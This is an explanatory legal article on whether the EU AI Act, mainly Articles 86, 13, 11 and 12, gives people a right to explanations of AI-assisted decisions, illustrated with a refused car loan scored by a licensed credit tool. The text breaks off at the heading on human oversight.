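# Does the EU AI Act require explanations of automated outputs? The provisions and their competing interpretations

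## What the Act regulates and what an explanation can mean

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Two of its 113 articles matter most for explaining why an AI system produced a particular result. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations make about them with the help of AI. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that customers can interpret the output.

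These provisions amount only in part to a duty to explain automated outputs. The right in Article 86 is express but limited. The organisation that used the system must explain a decision and the system's part in it. Providers owe the separate duty in Article 13 for the benefit of their customers. No article expressly requires an explanation of every output. Lawyers disagree about how much of such a duty nevertheless follows from reading these provisions together and alongside data protection law.

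### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act attaches heavier duties to uses that its drafters considered more dangerous. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices. Most of the Act's requirements apply to the next category, high-risk systems. Article 50 adds lighter disclosure duties for systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Most other AI software carries hardly any duties. General-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many different products, have a separate chapter that has little bearing on individual decisions.

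A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing its high-risk rules and narrowing the definition of a safety component. A component that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment did not change Annex III, Article 13 or Article 86.

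In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2025) places this regime in the tradition of EU product safety law. The provider checks before sale that the system meets the requirements, monitors it afterwards, and faces penalties for significant breaches. Laws of this type mostly regulate manufacturers and inspectors. They rarely include an individual right like the one in Article 86, which is one reason it fits the rest of the Act a little awkwardly.

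Annex III is the part that matters for people on the receiving end of decisions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* gives the full wording of its eight headings, which cover:

- biometrics: identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, recognising their emotions;
- critical infrastructure: safety components for digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity;
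- education: admissions, the marking of students' work, judging what level of education suits someone, detecting cheating in tests;
- employment: targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, assessing candidates, and decisions about promotion, dismissal, tasks and performance;
- essential services: eligibility for public benefits and healthcare, credit scoring, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, emergency calls and patient triage;
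- law enforcement: predicting who may become a victim or an offender, polygraphs, weighing evidence, profiling during investigations;
- migration, asylum and border control: polygraphs, risk assessment of travellers, help with asylum, visa and residence applications, identification;
- justice and democratic processes: helping judges to research and apply the law, influencing elections or how people vote.

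Most of these uses can change the course of a person's life. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives this as the reason for including education, since a system that handles admissions may affect a person's ability to earn a living. Critical infrastructure is the exception, and Article 86 excludes it.

Under Article 6, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, even if it falls under one of the list's headings. The provider must document that assessment before selling the system, and it may not reach that conclusion if the system profiles people, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their economic situation or performance at work, so a credit-scoring tool is very unlikely to qualify for this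 exception, though other tools might. Articles 13 and 86 both apply to high-risk systems, so a provider that wrongly classifies its system as not high-risk takes away the affected person's right to an explanation along with its own duties, at least until an authority objects.

### Providers, deployers and affected people

The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the Act's definitions of two of the three roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act does not define the affected person, although its definition of "AI literacy" uses the term. In Article 86, the term refers to the person subject to the deployer's decision.

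A bank that licenses a scoring tool is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own tool and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the phrase *has one developed* leaves open how much control or involvement makes a customer who commissions software its provider.

Roles can also change after the sale. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on the EU's code-sharing site, gives the example of a financial institution that uses a fraud-detection system to assess credit risk. Annex III exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, so the new purpose can make the system high-risk, and the institution then becomes its provider under Article 25. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access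 for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

This matters because the party that has to explain an output is often not the one that knows how the model works. The company that trained the model knows as much about it as anyone does, and the bank knows what it did with the score. The applicant knows neither, and under Article 86 can turn only to the bank. Article 13 is meant to close part of this gap by requiring the provider to inform the deployer, mainly through the instructions for use. Schnurr observes that the article's transparency obligations explicitly target deployers and do not mention end users.

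### Three levels of explanation

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a car loan. The bank enters her details into a scoring tool licensed from a software company, and the tool returns 41 out of 100. A loan officer looks at the score and the file and refuses the loan. Here the score is the output and the refusal is the decision. When she asks why, the bank could tell her several quite different things.

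It could describe the tool, a statistical model trained on the repayment records of past borrowers. The model uses income, existing debts and payment history, and it is less reliable for people with a short credit record. That is a system-level explanation. Every applicant would get the same one, and the software company could have written it before she applied.

It could explain the score of 41 by showing that two missed payments last spring lowered her score more than anything else, and that without them the tool would have returned 58. This is an output-level explanation, which concerns her case alone. Researchers call the second part a counterfactual explanation, which identifies what would have had to be different for the output to change.

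The explanation could instead be of the refusal. The bank rejects applicants who score below 50 unless they offer security, she offered none, and the officer also noticed that her employment contract ends in June. A decision-level explanation like this has to include the part the score played, but it doesn't have to cover how the score was produced.

A legislature can require any of these without the others. If banks only had to describe their tools, she would learn nothing about her own case. If they only had to explain refusals, she might learn that her score of 41 was too low but not why she got it. If they only had to explain the score, even a perfect explanation would not show whether the loan officer gave it any weight.

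Schnurr reads Article 86 as a decision-level right. He writes that it concerns the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure, not an explanation of the system's output. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* agrees, and adds that the deployer need not explain the logic guiding the decision. This is a natural reading of the words, but it creates a problem when the score alone determines the decision. If the bank automatically refuses everyone below 50, the score is nearly the only element of the decision. It is then hard to see how the bank could explain the main elements clearly and meaningfully without explaining the score of 41.

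Even official material blurs the distinction between an output and a decision. The summary on the European Commission's Article 86 page refers to "decisions made by high-risk AI systems", but the article itself covers decisions that the *deployer* takes on the basis of a system's output. The page warns that its summaries are not binding.

### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Article 3 does not define transparency, interpretability or explainability. It contained 68 numbered definitions when the Act was adopted, and the 2026 amendment did not add any for these terms.

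Schnurr finds no clear consensus in the technical literature on what transparency, explainability and interpretability mean, and notes that writers sometimes use the terms interchangeably. He cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which uses transparency for *what* happened in a system, explainability for *how* the system reached a decision, and interpretability for *why* it did so and what the result means to the user. He also cites a widely used survey by Arrieta and colleagues, who call a model transparent if people can understand it by itself, and who tie explainability to the details and reasons that make clear to a given audience how the model works.

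*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023), which compares computer science with the then draft Act, distinguishes interpretable from explainable systems differently. It calls a system interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled user to follow from input to output without help, and explainable if its outputs come with an automatically generated explanation. A simple linear formula is interpretable but not, on its own, explainable, because a list of its weights will mean nothing to a layperson.

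These definitions matter for Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". If *interpret* had the sense that Gyevnar and colleagues give to interpretability, the article would favour simple models and cast doubt on complex ones. In NIST's sense, it would come closer to requiring that the deployer understand what an output means and why the system produced it. In a more modest, ordinary English sense, a loan officer who knows that a score of 41 means an estimated one-in-ten chance of default can interpret the score without knowing why the applicant received it. The article's grammar gives this modest sense some support, because it describes interpreting as something the deployer does and doesn't present interpretability as a property of the model.

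Schnurr distinguishes interpretability in a broader sense, which means understanding how the system generally works, from interpretability in a narrow sense, which means understanding why it produced a certain output. These correspond closely to system-level and output-level explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues use the term "justification" for something different from both, an account of why a decision is a good one, which need not describe how anyone or anything arrived at it. For example, a self-driving car's stop for a pedestrian can be justified as lawful and safe, whatever its software computed. Much of what a bank tells a rejected customer is also justification in this sense.

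Gyevnar and colleagues also argue that computer scientists tend to treat transparency as an end in itself, a property of an algorithm, while lawyers treat it as a means to other ends, above all accountability. By the lawyers' standard, a technically faithful breakdown of the 41 could still be inadequate if the applicant could not use it to find an error in her file or contest the refusal.

### How courts interpret EU law

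Because the Act's definitions settle so little, much depends on the method of interpretation. The Court of Justice of the EU has the last word on what EU law means, and usually rules on it after a national court sends a preliminary reference. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the purpose of the law. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* applies the same three tests to the definitions of provider and deployer. The Court may also look at the drafting history, such as earlier versions of a clause or amendments that the legislature dropped, but this more often supports a reading than overturns one. The Court cannot rest a conclusion on an English word alone, because the Act exists in 24 official languages, all equally authentic.

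These tests do not all support the same reading. The wording gives more support to a narrow reading of Article 86, because it refers to the decision and the system's role and does not mention the reasons for an output. The context is more mixed. The article is in a section on remedies, close to the right to lodge a complaint, which suggests that an explanation should help someone challenge a decision. But its last paragraph limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, which makes it look more like a stopgap. The Act's purposes include both a high level of protection for fundamental rights and support for innovation, so each side can cite one of them.

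The recitals, the numbered passages of the preamble, do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. In this field, the dispute over how much a recital can establish began with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation takes a significant decision about them by solely automated means. It mentions a right to an explanation of the decision itself only in Recital 71, and scholars argued for years over whether that right existed. The AI Act's right to an explanation is in an article, so its existence is not in doubt, and the debate is now about what a deployer must explain.

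## The right of affected people to an explanation: the text of Article 86

Article 86(1) is a single sentence of 99 words. About two thirds of it sets the conditions under which a person has the right, and the rest describes what the deployer must provide. Paragraphs 2 and 3 limit the right where other laws apply, and Recital 171 adds a little about its purpose. The Act has no further rules on what such an explanation must contain, so much depends on the exact wording.

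### A decision by the deployer, based on an output

The right belongs to any "affected person subject to a decision". Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, takes this to include companies as well as individuals. The wording allows this reading because Article 86 does not use the narrower term "natural persons", which appears elsewhere in the Act. Including companies will rarely matter, because most uses in Annex III concern individuals, and the entry on credit scoring covers only individuals. Article 86 does not address people affected only indirectly by a decision, such as a husband who was counting on his wife's loan.

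The deployer must take a decision for the right to apply, so an output alone does not trigger it. If a recruitment tool ranks a candidate last and the employer never uses the ranking, Article 86 gives the candidate no right to an explanation of it. An employer that lets the tool automatically reject the bottom half of candidates has still taken a decision. Nizioł reads the article as covering both fully and partly automated decisions.

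The right is harder to apply when two organisations are involved. Suppose a credit agency runs the AI system and sells the scores to banks. The agency is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority, but it lends no money. The bank decides whether to grant the loan, but arguably it doesn't use the system and only buys the score. On a strict reading, neither is both the deployer and the decision-maker. Nizioł would follow a 2023 GDPR ruling of the Court of Justice and apply the right wherever the score has a decisive influence on the final decision. She also notes that, in practice, the bank may have no access to the agency's method.

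The phrase "on the basis of the output" is looser than the GDPR's wording, which covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A human making the final choice does not remove the right under Article 86. The article sets no threshold for how much the output must count. Recital 171 describes a decision based "mainly" on the output, and the summary in BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation, uses the same word. If a loan officer refused an application after weighing a score equally with four other factors, the article's wording could cover the refusal, but the recital's would not.

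The output must also come from an AI system as the Act defines one. The AI Act Service Desk's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the Commission's help site, states that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A scorecard whose points the bank's staff set by hand would probably fall outside the Act, even if its effect on someone was severe.

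Finally, the system must be listed in Annex III, other than in point 2 on critical infrastructure. Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I. A patient whose doctor relies on AI in a medical device therefore has no right under Article 86, unless the same system also falls under an Annex III entry such as emergency triage. Nizioł points out that the Commission can add or modify uses in Annex III, so the scope of the right can change without an amendment to Article 86.

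### Significant effects, and who judges the harm

The decision must produce legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The drafters took this test from Article 22 of the GDPR. Nizioł explains a legal effect as the creation, change or end of a legal relationship, and finds the idea of a similarly significant effect vague and dependent on context. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. Nizioł quotes a Polish commentary's example of a decision with no such effect, in which a website picks its display language from a visitor's IP address.

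The decision must also have an adverse impact on the person's health, safety or fundamental rights. Unusually, the article makes this depend on what "they consider" to be the case. Nizioł concludes that the affected person makes this assessment, and that it is subjective. But "consider" applies only to the adverse impact, so a person's opinion cannot make a trivial decision significant.

Fundamental rights include those in the EU's Charter, such as data protection, non-discrimination and consumer protection, so a person with a real grievance can usually name one. Nizioł infers that the right to an explanation could cover almost every decision that a deployer takes with a high-risk system. This slightly overstates its reach, because the significance test and the exclusion of Annex I still rule out some decisions. Article 86 leaves open whether people must give reasons for believing that a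 decision adversely affected them, and whether a deployer may refuse a request because that belief is unreasonable.

### What the deployer owes

A person who meets the conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things, the first of which is the system's role in the decision-making procedure. This would include what the system produced, at what stage, and how far the people involved could depart from that output. A tool that screens out applications before anyone reads them plays a different role from one that gives a second opinion afterwards.

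The other is "the main elements of the decision taken". Nizioł interprets this phrase using the Polish Code of Administrative Procedure, which requires an official decision to contain its legal basis, the ruling, and the factual and legal reasons. The factual reasons include the facts that the authority accepted, the evidence it relied on, and why it disbelieved the other evidence. This list is helpful for a benefits office but less so for a bank or an employer, which usually need no legal basis to turn somebody down. A national code can also only illustrate a term of EU law, but this one does suggest that a result without reasons would not be enough.

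The word *clear* concerns how the deployer words the explanation, and Nizioł compares it with the GDPR's requirement of plain language. *Meaningful* is harder to define. According to Recital 171, the explanation should give affected people a basis for exercising their rights, but the recital does not list those rights. If they include the right not to suffer discrimination, the explanation has to reveal much more than if they include only the right to complain that a bank did not disclose its use of AI. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not mention the "logic involved". Scholars and consumer groups disagree about whether deployers must nevertheless explain the reasons for an output.

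Article 86 sets out almost no procedure. The person has a right "to obtain" the explanation, which suggests that the deployer can wait for a request. The article sets no deadline, form or fee, and no duty to give reasons for a refusal. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a study for Austria's consumer ministry, notes that the article gives companies no detailed instructions on how to comply or what to disclose. BEUC wants official guidelines to fill some of these gaps. It wants deployers to provide explanations without being asked and to give reasons for any refusal within a short, fixed time.

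Article 86 also sets no time limit for requesting an explanation, but the record of the output may no longer exist if a person waits a year to ask. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Financial institutions, however, must keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires.

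### Where other laws restrict or replace the right

Under paragraph 2, the right does not apply to uses of AI systems for which EU or national law provides exceptions or restrictions. The obvious candidate is policing, where a suspect could learn of an investigation from a full explanation. National restrictions must comply with EU law, so a government cannot simply abolish the right for its own agencies. The paragraph contains no exception of its own for trade secrets, so a bank that wants to withhold details of a scoring tool on that ground has to find a restriction in another law. The article does not indicate which laws qualify.

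Paragraph 3 is more important for everyday decisions. It confines Article 86 to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC states in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical impact, partly for this reason. Nizioł argues that the two laws are complementary, because Article 86 covers partly automated decisions and decisions that involve no personal data, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers neither.

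If that is right, Article 86 mainly covers decisions in which a human took a real part. The hardest case for a narrow reading, a bank that automatically refuses everyone below a certain score, then falls mostly under the GDPR. But Article 86 applies "only to the extent" that EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere, and the text leaves unclear whether this means comparing the two rights element by element. If it does, a person might get the logic of the processing under the GDPR and still be able to demand the main elements of the decision under Article 86.

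Like the GDPR, the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit overlaps with Article 86. Member States have had to apply the directive since 20 November 2026. It gives borrowers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of their personal data, even if the processing is not fully automated. Article 86 may therefore add little for ordinary consumer loans.

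### How a system can drop out of the right

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk removes the right as well. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 6* page, posing no such risk includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption is available for four kinds of task, which Recital 53 illustrates:

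- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or spotting duplicates;
- improving something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted letter;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's marks that depart from the same teacher's usual grading, as long as the tool does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review;
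- preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating the documents.

In principle, this fits Article 86 quite well, because a person loses little by having no explanation of an output that could not have influenced the decision. The preparatory tasks are more problematic. A tool that summarises asylum files for a caseworker only prepares an assessment, but if it leaves out the one fact that supports the claim, that omission may decide the case. The provider is the first to judge whether such a tool materially influences the outcome.

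A provider that relies on the exemption must register the system in a public EU database. The Digital Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) kept that duty but deleted two of the fields, including a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk. The public can still look up which of the four conditions a provider invoked, but no longer why. National authorities are entitled to request the full assessment, but affected people are not. Article 6 also required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May.

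Credit scoring is safer than most uses, because no system that profiles people can qualify for the exemption.

### Notice, complaints and fines

People who don't know that a deployer used AI are unlikely to ask about it. Article 26(11), reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page, therefore requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system's use. This duty is wider than Article 86 in that it has no test of significant effects, but it requires much less, since a single sentence in an application form might satisfy it. Recital 93 adds that deployers should mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but the article itself includes none of this. For law enforcement, the information rules of the EU's directive on police data apply instead. Employers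 must also inform workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system in the workplace.

If a deployer refuses to explain, Article 85 lets any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. For a bank's lending, this will usually be the financial supervisor. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the article does not oblige it to rule on the individual case or order the deployer to answer. BEUC would like people to ask for an explanation first, then complain if it reveals a breach. Other remedies, including the courts, remain available. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies from Austria's Sozialministerium, states that an explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or suing.

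The *Article 99* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the provisions whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The list oddly omits Article 86, although the Austrian regulator RTR includes the right to explanation in its *Deployer obligations*. The only deployer duties listed are those in Articles 26 and 50. A bank that breaches Article 26 by failing to disclose its use of a high-risk system therefore risks a fine of that size. A separate fine for misleading information covers information given to authorities and the bodies that certify systems, not to affected people.

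A breach of Article 86 can still be penalised. Since July 2026, Article 99(1) has required Member States to lay down penalties for "any infringement" of the Act by providers, deployers and other operators, and it now expressly includes administrative fines among the options. The old wording referred to "infringements" and gave only warnings and non-monetary measures as examples. The penalty a bank could face for ignoring a request for an explanation will therefore depend on national law.

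The amendment goes further for a small group of companies. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can impose the €15 million or 3% fine for a breach of any applicable provision, including those not on the list. Its powers extend to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same corporate group. A model developer that screens job applicants with its own tool and refuses to explain a rejection could therefore face the full fine. An employer that bought a similar tool elsewhere would face whatever penalty its national parliament had set.

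### The refused car loan

The car loan applicant whom the bank turned down after its licensed tool scored her 41 out of 100 is a fairly easy case under Article 86, assuming the high-risk rules already apply. For Annex III systems, those rules apply from 2 December 2027.

| Words of Article 86(1) | The car loan |
|---|---|
| "subject to a decision" | Met. The bank refused her own application. |
| "taken by the deployer" | Met. The bank uses the tool under its own authority, and its loan officer refused. |
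| "on the basis of the output" | Met. The bank rejects scores below 50 without security, and she offered none. It would be doubtful if the officer had refused because of her expiring job contract and looked at the score only afterwards. |
| "listed in Annex III" | Met. Credit scoring is in point 5, and profiling rules out the Article 6(3) exemption. |
| "legal effects" or a similarly significant effect | Met, more safely by the second route. The refusal changes no existing contract, but it may leave her without a car. |
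| "they consider" | Up to her. She might believe that the tool used wrong data or disadvantages people on short contracts. |

The officer took a real part in the decision, so the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions may not apply. The consumer credit directive probably does, and Article 86 would then cover only what the directive leaves out. Suppose for the moment that it covers everything. The bank could send her a thin answer:

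> We assessed your application under our lending criteria. An AI system produced a credit score, which our loan officer considered together with the other information in your file. Your application did not meet our criteria.

This explanation is clear in that anyone can read it. It touches on the system's role by mentioning a score and an officer who considered it, but she cannot tell whether the score was decisive or a formality. The explanation gives at most one element of the decision, "our criteria". It is not meaningful by the standard of Recital 171 because it gives her nothing to check or dispute.

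A full answer might run as follows:

> An AI system from an outside supplier estimates how likely applicants are to repay. It gave you 41 out of 100. We refused your application mainly because we do not lend below 50 without security, and you offered none. Our loan officer also took into account that your employment contract ends in June. Your score was low chiefly because of two missed payments last spring. Without them it would have been 58.

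The first, second and fourth sentences cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure, including what it produced and how much weight that output had. The cut-off, the missing security and the job contract are the main elements of the decision. The bank has now arguably addressed everything paragraph 1 expressly requires.

The last two sentences of the letter go beyond that and explain the output. The bank must include them only if the reasons for a score are themselves a main element of the decision, or if an explanation without those reasons is not meaningful. They are also the most useful part of the letter, because they show her what to correct if she made those payments on time. Even then, Article 86 would not oblige the bank to reconsider, because it grants a right to an explanation but not to a review.

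The bank may not be able to write those sentences anyway. Its officer sees the number 41 on the screen, and what the officer can learn about how it was produced depends on what the software company built into the tool and included in the instructions for use.

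## Transparency, documentation and human oversight: the text of Articles 11 to 14

Articles 11 to 14 set out what providers of high-risk systems must build into them and document. When a bank licenses a credit-scoring tool, for example, the software company gives the bank instructions for use and keeps a much fuller technical file for the authorities to inspect, but the loan applicant receives neither.

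Articles 11 to 14 cover high-risk products under Annex I as well as the uses in Annex III. A hospital using an AI-based medical device can therefore expect instructions from the provider, even though Article 86 usually gives the patient no right to an explanation. The 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for products whose safety law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits. Articles 11 to 14 do not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft.

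### Transparency for the deployer

Article 13(1), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires a high-risk system to operate in a way that is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to make sense of its output and put that output to proper use. The provider must achieve this through design and development, so a long manual is not enough if deployers still cannot interpret the output.

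The paragraph's second sentence ties the required "type and degree of transparency" to the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter (Articles 16 to 27). Those include the deployer's duties to oversee the system and to tell people about its use, but not Article 86, which is in a later chapter. A software company could therefore argue that its tool only has to be transparent enough for a bank to use and supervise it properly, and that the bank is responsible for explaining a refusal to the applicant.

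Recital 72 weakens this argument. Under the recital, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* page, transparency should help deployers "to fulfil their obligations under this Regulation", including those under Article 86. A recital cannot change a cross-reference in an article, but it can support a generous reading of what type and degree of transparency is appropriate.

Most of the recital, however, describes knowledge of the system as a whole. It says deployers should understand how the system works and its strengths and weaknesses, be able to choose a suitable system, and know which uses the provider has ruled out. A bank can do all this without knowing why a particular applicant received a low score. The recital mentions outputs only once, where it says the instructions should cover oversight measures, including those that help deployers interpret outputs.

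### The instructions for use

The Act defines instructions for use as the information that the provider gives the deployer about, in particular, a system's intended purpose and proper use, as reproduced on the *Article 13* page by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 13(2) requires these instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and comprehensible to deployers. Recital 72 adds that providers should consider what their target deployers need and are likely to know. Instructions for a bank can therefore assume a knowledge of statistics that a loan applicant may not have, and the bank has to put anything it passes on to the applicant into plain language.

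Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents of the instructions for use. Some entries would suit the manual of any technical product, such as the provider's contact details, the hardware needed and the maintenance schedule. Others concern performance, including the accuracy measured in the provider's tests, the circumstances that may reduce it, foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", how well the system works for particular groups of people. Only points (b)(iv), (b)(vii) and (d) concern understanding an output.

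The word "explain" occurs only once in Articles 11 to 14, in point (b)(iv), which requires the provider's instructions to describe, "where applicable", the technical capabilities and characteristics that allow the system "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". The instructions cannot contain the explanation itself, because the software company writes them before the woman applies for her car loan. But the loan officer can learn from them that the results screen lists the inputs that lowered a score, and how far to trust that list.

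The phrase "where applicable" in point (b)(iv) can be read in two ways. If the tool has no such list, the software company may conclude that the point does not apply to it and leave the entry out. A company that built no explanation function would then have less to document than a competitor that did. The phrase could also exclude only systems whose outputs need no explaining, in which case every other provider would have to state what its system can and cannot do. A statement that a tool cannot supply reasons for its scores would be useful to a bank, which has to answer requests under Article 86. On either reading, "where applicable" limits only what the provider must describe. The design duty in Article 13(1) has no such qualification, so it still applies to a provider that leaves (b)(iv) blank.

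Point (b)(vii) requires, again "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. For the scoring tool, this would include the scale, the meaning of a given score and its margin of error. The requirement probably applies to most high-risk systems, since Article 13(1) assumes that deployers interpret outputs. A possible exception is a component that acts automatically without showing anybody a result.

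Point (d) covers the human oversight measures under Article 14, including "technical measures put in place to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs". It is not qualified by "where applicable", but it only requires the provider to report the measures it took. Whether the provider should have taken more depends on Articles 13(1) and 14.

The software company could satisfy all three points quite briefly:

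> Scores run from 0 to 100. A score of 41 means an estimated one-in-ten chance of default. For each score, the results screen lists the inputs that lowered it most and shows roughly what the score would have been without them. Staff should read this list before refusing an application, and should treat scores with caution if the applicant has a short credit record.

With a tool like this, the loan officer can tell the applicant about the two missed payments and the score of 58 she would have received without them. If the company had not built the list, the second half of the passage would contain only the warning about short credit records. The officer would still know what a score of 41 means, but not why the applicant got it. Scholars' main disagreement about the provider's duties is whether the company would then have complied with Article 13(1).

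The structure of the list gives the company some support. Points (b)(iv) and (b)(vii) separate information that explains an output from information that helps a deployer interpret it. If interpreting an output always required an explanation, the drafters would have had little need for both. This argument has limited weight, because legislative lists often overlap, and an explanation of an output will usually also help someone interpret it.

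Schnurr sorts the required information into three categories: the system's characteristics and performance, its risks, and whatever makes its outputs interpretable. He suggests that providers base their instructions on model cards, the short standard documents in which developers describe a model's purpose, test results and limits. He would have them add how the model fits into the wider system, because further processing can change what the user sees. If a scoring tool takes ten points off the model's result for anyone who has moved house recently, for example, an explanation of the model alone would miss part of the reason for the score. Schnurr thinks that information about characteristics and performance can generally also satisfy the requirements on interpreting outputs. CERRE members including Amazon and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project behind his paper, although he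 alone is responsible for its views.

### The technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before it sells the system or puts it into service, and to keep that documentation up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to check this. Notified bodies are independent organisations that certify products.

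The technical documentation must cover much more than the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page says the provider must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them. The provider must also state what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". Annex IV does not define *parameters*. In machine learning, the word usually means the internal numbers that a model learns in training, and a large model may have billions of them. More loosely, it could mean inputs such as income and payment history. An authority would learn much more from a description of these inputs, for instance that payment history generally counts for more than income. Even that would be a system-level explanation, which does not show how much either input counted for one applicant.

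Two other entries bear on the choice between a readable model and a complex one. The provider must record any trade-offs it made between technical solutions for meeting the Act's requirements. If the software company rejected a simple scoring formula in favour of a more accurate model that nobody can read, it would have to document that choice. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs. This requirement is stricter than the one for the instructions for use, which only have to describe the measures the provider took. An authority can compare the two documents and ask why a measure the provider considered necessary is missing from the product.

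Article 11 does not give deployers or affected people access to the technical documentation. The description of a system's "general logic" goes to the authorities, whereas the GDPR gives the people concerned a right to know the "logic involved". Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance without a notified body, so an authority will usually see the documentation only if it asks. Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form, an option the 2026 amendment extended to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The Commission has to design this form, and the form's level of detail will determine how much an authority can learn about many smaller providers' systems.

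The software company may know little about part of its product. If it built the scoring tool on another firm's model, Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs in order to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### What the logs can reconstruct

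Logs, the records that a system generates automatically while it runs, can show what it did on a particular day, which the provider's general description cannot. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Explaining a past output to the person concerned is not among them, although the log may be the only evidence of what happened.

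Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. A suspect's lawyer could use the log to find out which image produced the match and which officers verified it, but the required entries would not show why the system matched the two faces.

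For all other systems, the provider decides what to log, as long as the log serves the three purposes. Suppose the scoring tool records the applicant's data, the model version and the score. Months later, the software company could run the same data through the same version and apply an explanation method to the result. If the log omits the data, or the company has not kept the old version, it may be impossible to find out why the tool returned 41.

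The bank may not have the log either. It has to keep logs only if they are under its control, and if the tool runs on the software company's servers, the company may hold them. Article 19 then requires the company to keep them. Article 13(3)(f) requires the instructions to describe, "where relevant", how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

Even a complete technical log leaves out much of the decision. For the car loan, it might show that the loan officer opened the file at 10.14, but not that the officer was worried about the expiring job contract. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough for compliance, because many serious failures arise between people and the system, for example when nobody is sure who should check a result. This argument is easier to accept as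 advice than as a reading of Article 12, which expressly requires a log to identify the people involved only for biometric identification. That limit suggests that the legislature did not require this for other systems.

### Human oversight

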